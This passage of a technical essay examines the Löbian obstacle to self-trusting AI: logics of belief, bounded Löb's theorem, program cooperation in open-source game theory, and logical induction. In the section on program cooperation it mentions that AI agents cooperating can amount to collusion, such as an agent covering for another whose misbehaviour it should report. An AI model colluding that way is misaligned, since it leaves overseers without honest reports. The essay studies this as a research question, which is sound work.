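But a person who follows all six steps doesn't conclude that the lamp is on. They decide that something must be wrong with the argument, perhaps without knowing what, and go on trusting their judgement about lamps. So people violate at least one of the conditions, probably closure, because they treat an absurd conclusion as evidence against the steps that led to it. A single contradiction in a system such as PA makes every sentence provable, but a person with contradictory beliefs doesn't usually infer everything else from them. A reasoner that approximately meets the conditions therefore won't necessarily face an approximate version of the obstacle.

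Perhaps such gaps would close as a system improves itself. One of the 2016 reviewers guessed that MIRI expected self-modifying agents to rewrite themselves until they fit a good formal theory of reasoning. Soares found this fairly plausible, but it was not among his main concerns. He worried more that an advanced AI would have reasons to correct its irrationalities, so a safety measure that depends on one might not last. If only sloppiness allows a reasoner to trust itself, a less sloppy successor might lose that trust. This assumes that refusing to follow the lamp argument is irrational, but refusing seems sensible.

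### Which logics of knowledge and belief fail

Ahrenbach applies the conditions to the logics that philosophers, computer scientists and game theorists use to model knowledge and belief. The standard ones all include closure under inference and necessitation, the rule that the agent knows or believes every theorem of the logic. Ahrenbach argues that they should also allow self-referential sentences, because humans can reason about such sentences and advanced artificial agents will be able to as well. If they do, Löb's theorem applies to exactly those logics that include positive introspection.

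He examines four systems. S5 is the most common logic of knowledge, and KD45 is perhaps the most common logic of belief. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed S4 for knowledge, and Kraus and Lehmann combined knowledge and belief in one system.

| Logic | Source of positive introspection | Result with self-reference |
|---|---|---|
| S5 (knowledge) | Follows from the truth axiom, Kφ → φ, and negative introspection, ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | The agent knows every sentence |
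| S4 (knowledge) | An axiom | The agent knows every sentence |
| KD45 (belief) | An axiom | The agent believes a contradiction, which another axiom rules out |
| Kraus and Lehmann (both) | For knowledge, as in S5. For belief, it follows because the agent knows what it believes, and believes what it knows | Both operators fail |

S5 and S4 fail because their truth axiom is the soundness schema with K in place of □. By necessitation, the agent knows every instance of this axiom, and Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows every φ. KD45 has no truth axiom, since beliefs can be false, but it has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction, which is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥. The argument then follows Gödel's second theorem, with belief in place of proof. The agent believes the axiom by necessitation, so by Löb's theorem it believes ⊥.

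One way out would be to drop the truth axiom and let Löb's theorem hold. The agent would then be what Smullyan called modest, confident in particular beliefs for which it has reasons but not in its beliefs generally. Ahrenbach thinks that giving up the principle that knowledge is true would need a philosophical defence, which he leaves for others. He weakens positive introspection instead. His replacement axiom, Reasonable Belief, is

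$$B\varphi \to \neg B\neg K\varphi$$

An agent that believes φ doesn't believe that it fails to know φ. A still weaker alternative, Supported Belief, requires only that the agent doesn't *know* that it fails to know φ. He rejects the stronger axiom Bφ → BKφ, which he calls Overconfident Belief, by which the agent takes all its beliefs to be knowledge. This axiom would bring back positive introspection, because the agent believes whatever it knows.

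The repair seems right for belief, but it doesn't save knowledge. Let δ be a sentence equivalent to "I do not know δ":

1. If I know δ, then δ is true, by the truth axiom. But then I do not know δ.
2. So I do not know δ, whatever else is the case.
3. This is what δ states, so the logic proves δ.
4. By necessitation, I know δ, which contradicts step 2.

Philosophers call this the knower paradox. It uses the truth axiom and necessitation, both of which Ahrenbach keeps for knowledge, and it does not use positive introspection. His soundness proof for the new logics covers only the axioms he lists, and none of these supplies a sentence like δ. If we add the self-referential sentences that he says a logic for humans must have, the logics become inconsistent.

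His evidence that standard logics already contain such sentences is also weaker than it looks. He points to common knowledge in game theory, where φ is common knowledge if φ is true and everybody knows that φ is common knowledge. This definition is circular, but S5 with common knowledge is still consistent. The sentence about the lamp is different because its "if" part refers to belief in the sentence itself, and ordinary logics of knowledge can't construct that. An agent can construct such sentences if it can treat its beliefs as text, or its program as a number, and do arithmetic on them. An AI that can read its source code could do this, so condition 3 is probably the easiest for an AI to meet.

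Ahrenbach concludes that S5 and the other logics are bad models of people, because people don't know or believe everything. Anyone who doubts the middle claim can likewise start from the fact that a reasoner does trust itself and conclude that it fails one of the conditions.

### Relying on reasoning that nobody can predict

The best argument for the middle claim starts from the idea that a capable agent has to reason about things it doesn't have time to work out fully. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone might know exactly how the machine works and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because working it out would take too long. They argue that almost all practical reasoning is like this, including any reasoning about what a piece of software will do.

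Software that thinks is even harder to verify. Verification tools could show that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but an artificial general that runs a whole war will come up with strategies that nobody has listed in advance. To rely on it, we need general beliefs about how it reasons. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* stresses that the problem includes reasoning about systems very similar to oneself, and about oneself. Demski and Garrabrant note that we plan to some level of detail and trust our future selves to figure out the rest.

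Soares and Fallenstein want an agent to be able to argue that a similar successor's reasoning is sound because its own reasoning is sound. Löb's theorem blocks this argument in a formal system.

All of this shows that a capable agent needs some form of self-trust, but not that the trust must be a proof. People trust a calculator because it has been right before, and they trust their own arithmetic, somewhat less, for the same reason. A track record supports the general belief that a method is reliable without supporting every instance of □φ → φ. One of the 2016 reviewers made this objection and thought the obstacle was probably not an issue for probabilistic reasoners who use the kind of evidence humans have about their own reliability. Soares agreed with most of the review. He also agreed that principled probabilistic reasoning would most likely not meet analogous problems, and remarked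 that humans manage to more or less trust themselves most of the time. This concession makes the middle claim difficult to hold in full.

In an online discussion in 2013, Paul Christiano granted that an impossibility proof for logic-based agents has limited relevance to other agents, but he pointed out that nobody had a formal framework that could capture the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". Humans manage to reason this way, but that doesn't tell us how to build a machine that does. This gap in our understanding makes the problem worth studying, but it doesn't give us a reason to expect the machine to fail.

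*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives a shorter argument for the middle claim. It says that a highly intelligent system ought to be able to reason with logic, and then supposes an agent that uses a system at least as strong as PA. The first step is surely correct, but an agent that can use a formal system may also have other ways to reach conclusions. Mathematicians use PA and also believe that it is sound, for reasons that PA can't express. An AI could similarly treat a proof checker as a very reliable instrument. It would then accept a successor's proofs in PA without needing PA to prove its own soundness.

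### Starting with the simple case

The weak claim rests on an argument about method. A reader of Patrick LaVictoire's introductory notes on Löb's theorem in MIRI's research asked him why all AI systems should correspond to formal systems, since numerical methods solve particular cases of many problems that have no general solution in pure mathematics. LaVictoire answered that researchers study deterministic objects in formal systems because they can prove theorems about them, and didn't claim that all AI systems correspond to such systems. He compared the approach to looking under the streetlight before going further into the darkness. He hoped that many of the phenomena would survive the addition of randomness and limited computing power, and cited a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length as one that does.

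MIRI's research guide similarly explains that the institute began with simplified settings because there are questions about reliable reasoning that nobody can answer even there. MIRI's work therefore came to look more like pure mathematics than software engineering. Soares told the reviewers that logic happens to be the main tool mathematicians have for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7", and that MIRI would gladly use better tools as they appeared.

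The technical agenda adds a historical precedent to Yudkowsky's comparison with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, a search through the tree of possible moves and replies. No computer could complete that search, but the description removed Poe's confusion. Still, the precedent gives little reason to expect the Löbian obstacle in other kinds of reasoner. Shannon's ideal player would win its games given enough time, but the logic-based agent fails however much time it has, so it is not yet an ideal that practical systems could approximate.

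When a reviewer objected that real agents will reason by heuristics, Soares replied that if the heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work too well either. Whether that is right depends on where the ideal fails. In everyday speech, people successfully use the rule that "P" is true if and only if P. Tarski's theorem shows that this rule is inconsistent in a language that can describe itself, but it causes trouble only with peculiar sentences such as "this sentence is false". Soares's reply doesn't establish whether self-trust is similar, with paradoxes that a heuristic reasoner can ignore, or whether it fails in ordinary cases once an agent starts to rewrite itself.

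The same reviewer suggested easier solutions, such as a long but finite chain of systems, or an agent made of modules that it can improve separately. Soares replied that MIRI had tried the modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help. He said that finite chains help in a sense, but that MIRI wasn't planning to run arithmetical agents that needed a finite supply of self-trust. MIRI regarded the obstacle as a symptom and hoped to learn about the underlying problem. This is a reasonable research strategy, but it makes the weak claim hard to test, because removing the obstacle from a particular model can be dismissed as treating only the symptom.

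The streetlight comparison comes from a joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there, although he dropped them elsewhere. Whether the method works depends on how many results carry over, which researchers have to check one result at a time. Fallenstein and Soares had one example of a result that carried over by 2014. A system by Christiano and colleagues that replaces proofs with probabilities, partly to get around the Löbian obstacle, was also subject to the procrastination paradox.

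### Systems that people choose to verify

The remaining argument is that engineers might have to make an AI at least partly like a formal system for it to be safe, even if most possible minds are nothing like one.

MIRI made this case in a 2013 conversation about its strategy with Holden Karnofsky, who evaluated charities for donors, and two researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, compared the task to writing autopilot software. He said that engineers who need guarantees about a system's behaviour choose a very different architecture from those who only want to solve a problem with little effort. He also said that the easiest and fastest route to artificial general intelligence was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". So MIRI was arguing that a safe AI would have to be designed for verification from the start,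 not that AI in general would be verifiable.

MIRI also did not want to prove everything. Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would accept a vision system based on statistical learning as a component of a safe AI. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy with it, as long as the learning algorithm was well understood and the component made no decisions about what to do. He wanted rigour for the parts that control the AI's policy and how it modifies itself, because an error there could permanently change the AI's purpose.

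Steinhardt suspected that MIRI was demanding a theorem prover where statistical tests would do. Yudkowsky answered that if a machine passed a thousand independent trials, he would trust it on the next trial of the same kind. But he argued that a system that becomes superintelligent meets conditions that no earlier trial included, and he doubted that testing could give even 90 per cent confidence in it. When Steinhardt objected that the brain has no small core whose failure ruins everything, and that it keeps working when parts of it are removed, Yudkowsky replied that brains can't edit their own code.

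In a separate online exchange with Steinhardt, a participant in MIRI's workshops turned this into a thought experiment. In it, a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to become superintelligent by making billions of small changes to itself, and judges each change by careful human reasoning. The participant expected the emulation either to end up with different values or to stop early, because ordinary reasoning could not provide enough confidence in each change. The only way the participant knew to reach that confidence was formally verified proof.

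This would make proof attractive to the AI itself as well as to its designers. Fallenstein and Soares think self-improving systems will probably use some form of formal logic whenever they want very high confidence in a property of a future version's code. The prediction is plausible, but it concerns systems that use proofs for particular purposes, and such a system may have other grounds for trusting its proof checker.

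Verified self-modification also has supporters outside MIRI. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes requiring programs that can inspect and modify themselves to supply a proof with each modification, and argues that advances in verification and large language models make this worth revisiting. Whether the Löbian obstacle affects such a design depends on what the proofs have to establish. A proof that a change keeps the program within its memory limit doesn't rely on any later proof. The obstacle appears when the system has to prove that every change it will later accept, based on proofs it hasn't yet seen, will also serve its goal.

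## Does the obstacle remain for agents with limited time or only probabilities?

If the Löbian obstacle affects every capable reasoner, it should remain in more realistic models. The basic model ignores that real agents have limited time and memory and are rarely certain of anything.

### A finite universe

According to current physics, our universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information, or 10⁹⁰ if we leave out gravity. Hibbard argues in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* that an agent in such a universe does not need PA, which describes infinitely many numbers, so it can avoid the problems that come with PA.

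A world with finite information has finitely many states. If we also limit the length of the agent's history and round its probabilities and utilities to a finite set of values, only finitely many environments, policies and agent programs remain. "For all x" then stands for a long list of statements joined by "and", and "there is an x" for a long list joined by "or". A computer could settle any such statement by checking each item on the list. The resulting theory is consistent, it proves or refutes every sentence in its language, and a program can decide which sentences it proves. A computer can even determine whether a deterministic program with limited memory will ever stop, because the program must either stop or return to an earlier state.

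Löb's theorem doesn't apply to this theory because the theory doesn't include PA. A builder could go through everything a given successor might encounter and check whether any of its actions would fail, without ever needing the soundness schema.

The mathematics is right, but the check is too long to carry out. A memory of only 300 bits has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Recording one bit about each would exceed the information capacity of the universe, excluding gravitational degrees of freedom. A real agent must reason about its successor in general terms, using arguments short enough to write down, and the obstacle arises in such arguments.

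Hibbard partly concedes the point. He considers limits on memory and speed more serious than the logical problems of PA, and he notes that an agent can't use its limited resources to work out what it would do with greater ones. He proposes that the agent learn this from experience. It records how much utility followed each past action, includes these records in its model of the world, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. If extra computing power has helped before, the model can predict that more of it will help again. He compares this to chess programs, whose strength depends so regularly on how many moves they look ahead that we can estimate an improved program's strength before anyone builds it.

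Löb's theorem does not apply to an agent that judges improvements by a pattern in its own record. But that pattern is a poor guide to improvements that differ from all the earlier ones.

### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents that search only for proofs up to a certain length. We can write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters". Critch measures length in characters because even a proof with few lines can have a line too long for any computer to store.

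For any particular φ and k, the limit on proof length removes the obstacle, because PA proves □ₖφ → φ. Only finitely many texts have k characters or fewer, so a proof in PA can check them all. If one of them proves φ, then PA proves φ, and therefore also □ₖφ → φ. If none of them does, PA proves that □ₖφ is false, and □ₖφ → φ follows. But a proof that checks every text is vastly longer than k, so it's useless to an agent that can only handle proofs of about k characters. The agent needs one short proof that covers all the cases at once.

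Critch's theorem restricts such general proofs. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough:

If the system proves "for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)", then there is a number K such that the system proves "for all k > K, p(k)".

The system therefore cannot prove in general that its proofs of p(k) up to length f(k) are reliable unless it can prove p(k) itself for every large k. Under the bounded theorem, the obstacle remains for any builder that wants a general argument.

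The proof follows Löb's, except that every step now has a cost in characters:

- Combining a proof of A → B with a proof of A adds a fixed number of characters.
- Applying a general theorem to a particular k costs about as many characters as it takes to write k. In binary notation this is roughly log k, so even 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 333 digits.
- Checking a proof inside the system costs more. If φ has a proof of k characters, the system can prove □ₖφ in at most E(k) characters, where E is a function that depends on the system. The system must also be able to prove this about itself.

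To exceed all these proof lengths combined, Critch requires f to grow faster than E applied to any constant multiple of log k. He expects E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in practical proof checkers, because checking a line mostly means comparing pieces of text. If so, f(k) = k is far more than enough. He also assumes that the system can introduce abbreviations, as real proof software does. The estimate of E seems reasonable, but Critch didn't prove it for any particular system.

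### Two programs that cooperate because they can prove it

Critch used the theorem to analyse the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets one more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, so the standard theory predicts that both will defect when they play only once.

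Suppose two programs play this game and can read each other's source code. If each cooperates only with exact copies of itself, two identical programs will cooperate, but adding a comment to one of them makes both defect. Critch's alternative, FairBotₖ, searches all proofs of at most k characters for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

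What does FairBotₖ do against a copy of itself? Each program seems to be waiting for the other, so we might expect both searches to run out and both programs to defect. Critch reports that he had put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them at first gave the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one. Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". The correct argument is:

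1. Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most k characters.
2. Both programs look through all proofs of that length, so both find a proof of p(k).
3. Each has now found a proof that its opponent cooperates, so each cooperates, and p(k) is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the text of the program and work for every k. So the system proves "for all k, □ₖp(k) → p(k)".
5. By the bounded theorem, with f(k) = k, the system proves p(k) for every k above some K.
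6. If the system is sound, p(k) is true for all these k, and the two programs cooperate.

The sentence p(k) closely resembles Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability. FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy if and only if there is a short enough proof that it does. The proof avoids the endless waiting because it never traces the two searches. It applies a general argument of fixed length to one number k, so its length grows far more slowly than k.

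No opponent can exploit FairBot. If the opponent defects, a sound system contains no proof that it cooperates, so FairBot defects too. Critch also extended the result to pairs of different programs, possibly written in different programming languages and with different limits on proof length. Two such programs cooperate if each cooperates upon finding a proof that the other will, and each allows longer proofs when its opponent's program is longer. If checking proofs takes as little computation as he expects, raising each limit by seven times the square of the length of the opponent's program would be enough.

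FairBot does not give up an available payoff by cooperating, even if the two programs run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. A program that printed "defect" to collect 3 once its opponent had decided to cooperate would not be FairBot, and the opponent, having read its code, would have found no proof that it cooperates.

Ahrenbach describes Critch's result as a solution to the Löbian obstacle that "leans into Löb", but it solves a different problem. A proof of p(k) makes p(k) true because the programs respond to it by cooperating, which is why the system can prove □ₖp(k) → p(k). An agent that wants to approve a successor needs the same implication for sentences such as "flipping switch 1 turns on the lamp", and proving that sentence has no effect on the wiring.

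Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents based on his weakened logics would cooperate. They might not, because step 5 depends on the system's ability to prove that its proofs are provable. That ability corresponds to positive introspection, the principle Ahrenbach weakens to avoid Löb's theorem.

### The same result in a fully specified system

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) replaced Critch's assumptions with theorems about one particular system. The system is PA with two extra constants, which stand for "cooperate" and "defect". A proof's length is its number of symbols, and the system needs no abbreviations. Duclaux and colleagues also prove that the computation needed to check a proof is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length, rather than assuming that it is proportional to that length.

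This bound is much weaker but still sufficient, because the argument only requires checking proofs whose length is at most some fixed power of log k, and k eventually becomes far larger than any such power. However, k may have to be very large before this happens. For example, when k is about 10³⁰, its base-2 logarithm is about 100, and 100 to the power of 16 is 10³², which is still larger than k. Duclaux and colleagues prove that FairBot cooperates with itself above some threshold, but they don't calculate the threshold.

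The whole theory is written in Lean 4, a language in which a small trusted program checks every proof. The code has about 159,000 lines, 96,000 of them on how much computation it takes to check proofs. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it, and the researchers designed the definitions and statements. A reader has to trust only the checker, ten definitions and an existing library of logic, not the agents.

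One of their theorems settles the open question of how FairBot plays against its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the programs and proofs turns FairBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into FairBot. Every proof becomes another valid proof of the same length, so each search succeeds or fails as before. The two programs therefore play opposite actions against each other. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

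Another theorem concerns a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". If the program can search through long enough proofs, it defects against everyone. This corrects an earlier paper by Critch and two co-authors, which held that the program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. A proof that the program defects would also prove the conditional, since "if I cooperate" would be false, and the program would then defect. So the proof system can prove that if "this program defects" has a short enough proof, it is true. The bounded theorem then implies that the program defects. This is the five-and-ten problem, so limiting the length of proofs doesn't get rid of it.

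### What it costs to prove that a search fails

An agent with limited resources may also have to prove that another agent's search will find nothing, which can take a longer proof than any the search considered. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that looks for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found one, it would cooperate, and the proof system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore contains no such proof, so the program defects, but any proof that it defects is longer than k symbols. A proof that the search fails needs only a few more lines to become a proof that the program defects, so it must also be longer than k symbols, minus the length of those lines.

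The same difficulty affects consistency. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". If the system is consistent, it can prove Con(n) for each n, because this is a finite check. But the proof needs at least nᵉ symbols, for some fixed e above zero. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether a proof of about n symbols always exists. They studied 78 pairings among twelve programs, and the outcomes of nine depend on the answer.

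When proofs are limited in length, Gödel's second theorem becomes a question of resources. An agent can prove that no proof up to a given length leads to a contradiction in its system, but doing so may take more resources than it has. This obstacle is milder than the original one, though it gets worse if a successor can handle longer proofs than its builder.

### Cooperation between programs that know less about each other

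Duclaux and colleagues also calculated which of eight programs would prevail if players could choose among them. They used payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for its victim. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium, a state in which neither player gains by switching to another program. There were also fully cooperative equilibria, and in all of them each player chose FairBot with probability at least 1/9. They then simulated populations in which successful programs become more common, and every population ended in full cooperation. When they added two more programs, 97.5 per cent of the populations did.

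In a further experiment, the programs couldn't read each other's code. Each received only a signal, a set of probabilities for which program it was facing, and cooperated if it was confident enough that the opponent was one it would cooperate with. The researchers varied the required confidence and how much of the uncertainty about the opponent the signal removed. With a required confidence of 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signal removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. With a required confidence of 0.5, 14 per cent was enough, or 7 per cent for signals based on similarities in the code. Programs that required certainty had to know exactly which program they faced in order to cooperate.

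Duclaux and colleagues are interested in this because cooperation between AI agents can be collusion, for example when one agent is supposed to report another's misbehaviour. Their results concern small programs whose behaviour they derived from theorems, without running any proof searches. Some of the figures also depend on the open question about Con(n), and they adopted one answer by convention. With the other answer, 95.9 per cent of populations still reached full cooperation when programs could read each other's code, but the sharp threshold disappeared in the experiment with partial knowledge. They expect transparency to have this effect in large language models too, but these experiments don't test that.

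### Probabilities that describe themselves

Limiting the length of proofs leaves Löb's theorem largely intact. Probabilities change more, because an agent that uses them doesn't have to accept or reject a sentence outright. Self-reference still causes trouble, however, if the agent knows its own probabilities exactly. Write P(φ) for the probability that a system gives to φ, and let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 1":

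- If P(G) is less than 1, the system is certain of this. But this is what G states, so the system is certain of G, and P(G) is 1.
- If P(G) is 1, the system is certain of this too. It is then certain that G is false, so P(G) is 0.

Both cases end in a contradiction. The probabilistic logic from MIRI's first workshop, which Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász wrote up in 2013, escapes by leaving exact values open. Its reflection principle applies to every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

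$$\text{if } a < P(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } P\big(a < P(\varphi) < b\big) = 1$$

The system can place its own probabilities within ranges as narrow as we like, but it never has to be certain of an exact value. In this logic, P(G) is 1. The system is certain that P(G) is above 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, but also that it is below 1. Any finite number of these statements can be true together, so no contradiction follows. In effect, the system treats P(G) as less than 1 by an infinitely small amount. This is false, but no finite calculation within the system is enough to detect the error. The procrastination paradox also affects this logic, and the agents in it make a similar mistake.

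The proof that suitable probabilities exist uses a fixed-point theorem. Each assignment of probabilities has a set of assignments that describe it correctly, in the sense of the reflection principle. The theorem guarantees that at least one assignment belongs to its own set, and so describes itself correctly. This shows that a system can know its own probabilities almost completely without contradiction. But the theorem gives no method for finding such an assignment, so the result doesn't provide an algorithm that an agent could run.

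### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm for handling uncertainty about facts that a reasoner could in principle work out, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, because it requires a sentence to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, so a reasoner who obeyed the theory would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. The algorithm meets the theory's requirement only in the limit, as its computing time grows.

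"Logical Induction" treats each sentence as a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. A separate process publishes theorems. On day n, it might release every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Traders buy and sell based on the day and the prices so far. A trader can be any strategy that a program can compute in a time that grows no faster than some power of n.

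A trader exploits the market if its profits can grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Garrabrant and colleagues call a market that no such trader can exploit a logical inductor. Suppose the market always charged 30 cents for a share that pays $1 if the nth digit of π is a 7, and that no fast program could predict these digits. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sold one share a day would earn 20 cents a day on average. No trader can keep making this profit forever against a logical inductor, so its price for these shares approaches 10 cents.

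To set the prices, the algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders, keeps each within a budget and combines their orders. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit, whatever the truth turns out to be. Such prices exist only because each trader's orders must change gradually as prices change. The reason is again a self-referential sentence, "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the share will pay a dollar, so traders should buy. At 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and the share is worthless, so they should sell. If they could switch abruptly at 50 cents, no price would be stable. A trader whose orders change gradually must pass through a point where it neither buys nor sells, and the price can settle there.

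If the sentence mentions 80 cents instead, its price approaches 80 cents as the days pass, coming so close that no fast trader can tell whether it is above or below. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend who can read your beliefs with a brain scanner and asks how likely it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will assign this very claim a probability below 80 per cent. If you were confident either way, you would be wrong, so you hover around 80 per cent. As in the 2013 logic, the paradox disappears because nobody has access to the exact value.

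The market also gives a probabilistic version of the gap between proving each case and proving all of them. A logical inductor learns to be almost certain that any particular long search for a contradiction in PA will find none, well before the search ends. But its probability for "PA is consistent" stays away from both 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor disproves that statement.

### Trusting tomorrow's prices

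A logical inductor also gains a form of self-trust. Garrabrant and colleagues summarise the theorem roughly as follows, where p is any probability:

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

The left-hand side is today's probability for φ, given that the later probability will be above p. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as the days pass". Even if the market now gives φ a low probability, its probability for φ given that it will later put φ above 95 per cent is about 95 per cent or more. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, describes this as "strong trust in their own reasoning process".

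This resembles □φ → φ, with high probability in place of proof, and it covers sentences that the market hasn't yet settled. Löb's theorem still holds for the system that supplies the theorems, but it doesn't turn this kind of trust into a contradiction, because the trust is incomplete and has a deliberate exception. The exception covers sentences such as "my later probability for this sentence will be below 50 per cent". If the later probability is 50 per cent or more, the sentence is false, so a good reasoner shouldn't trust its later self about it. The exact theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually around p. A person who rejects the previous section's argument about the lamp but still trusts their own judgement about lamps behaves in much the same way.

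So probabilities provide the general confidence in later conclusions that a logic-based agent lacks, which is a serious problem for the claim that every capable reasoner faces the obstacle. But this result doesn't yet give us an agent that can approve its successors, mainly because the theorem describes the long run. It concerns infinite sequences of sentences, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the known bounds on how fast the errors shrink are poor. An agent that must decide now whether to install a particular rewrite has no guarantee about its current probabilities.

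The theorem also covers only the later prices of the same market, provided nothing interferes with it. A successor is usually a different program. It may have new traders or a different source of theorems, so its builder would need a separate reason to trust its beliefs.

Finally, a logical inductor has beliefs but makes no decisions, though a related theorem comes fairly close to describing one. Suppose an agent may buy a bundle of goods and will later estimate the bundle's value. Given that the later estimate will be above 70 cents, the value the agent expects today is about equal to the later estimate it expects. The agent could therefore leave the purchase to its later self. But to choose among its own actions, the agent needs beliefs about what would happen if it took each one, and self-trust does not protect those beliefs from the five-and-ten problem.

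### Estimates that a new argument can overturn

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for a way to reason about mathematical statements without waiting for proofs. They propose a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and always returns a best guess, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. If the arguments give no reason to think two events are related, the estimator should treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities.

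The main example is pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we expect about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N. This number grows without limit, so the estimate assigns a probability of 1 to the claim that there are infinitely many pairs, which nobody has proved. The same reasoning also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, which is wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A probability of 1 in this kind of reasoning accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that somebody will find a better argument.

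Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, and they know of no estimator that has them all. They deliberately leave out a seventh, that a valid new argument should never move the estimate further from the truth, which they don't expect even the best estimator to satisfy. For example, suppose an estimate of 100 happens to be correct because two unnoticed effects cancel out, one doubling the number and the other halving it. A valid argument that reveals only the doubling changes the estimate to 200.

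The missing property is a very strong form of self-trust. An agent that had it could count on a later version of itself, which had considered more arguments, to come at least as close to the truth on every question. Without it, the agent can at best expect its later estimates to be better on the whole. This limit doesn't come from self-reference, so an agent would face it even if Löb's theorem were false. It also seems much easier to accept, since people take the same risk when they change their minds after hearing a new argument.

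| Relaxation | Does Löb's theorem still hold? | Does the agent gain self-trust? |
|---|---|---|
| A finite world with a complete theory | No, because the theory does not include PA | In principle, but only through checks too long to carry out |
| Proofs of limited length | Yes, in a version for large enough limits | Only case by case, and at a cost. Two programs can, however, prove that they will cooperate |
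| Probabilities with the reflection principle | For proofs, but not for the probabilities | In part. The probabilities describe themselves almost exactly, but the existence proof gives no algorithm, and the procrastination paradox remains |
| Logical induction | For the published theorems, but not for the prices | Yes, for the market's own later beliefs, in the long run |
| Heuristic estimators | Unknown, since no known estimator has the desired properties | Not on every question, because a valid argument can make an estimate worse |

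## Do learning systems reason in the way these models assume?

Most current AI systems are learning systems. A neural network's behaviour comes from its parameters, which are numbers that a training program adjusts until the network does well on its data or earns more reward. Nobody writes axioms for it, and it doesn't search for a proof before it acts. Critics have therefore doubted since 2013 that we can learn much about the AI people will build from results about logic-based agents, and one of their first arguments was about humans.

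### People as a counterexample

In the online discussion of the 2013 draft on tiling agents, a commenter pointed out that natural and cultural evolution produced humans, who plan and change their habits without being stopped by Löb's theorem. This happened without anyone studying the obstacle, so the commenter argued that ordinary AI development should get past it too. In the commenter's more careful version, either AI will never need a solution, or developers will find one while making their systems work. This argument is hard to dismiss, because an AI that can't rely on its own later decisions can't plan, and its developers would notice.

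Christiano replied with a parody, saying that by the same argument nobody should have bothered to formalise logic, because humans also reason without a formalised system of deduction. The commenter answered that the original argument implies only that AI will get past the obstacle, not how. That seems right. Christiano made a better point when he said that people might build a powerful AI by trial and error without understanding it. He said that someone who had never heard of proofs or probabilities could perhaps build a neural network by experiment, but that knowing about proofs and probabilities helps in predicting what a very powerful network will do. This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't show that the network would face the obstacle.

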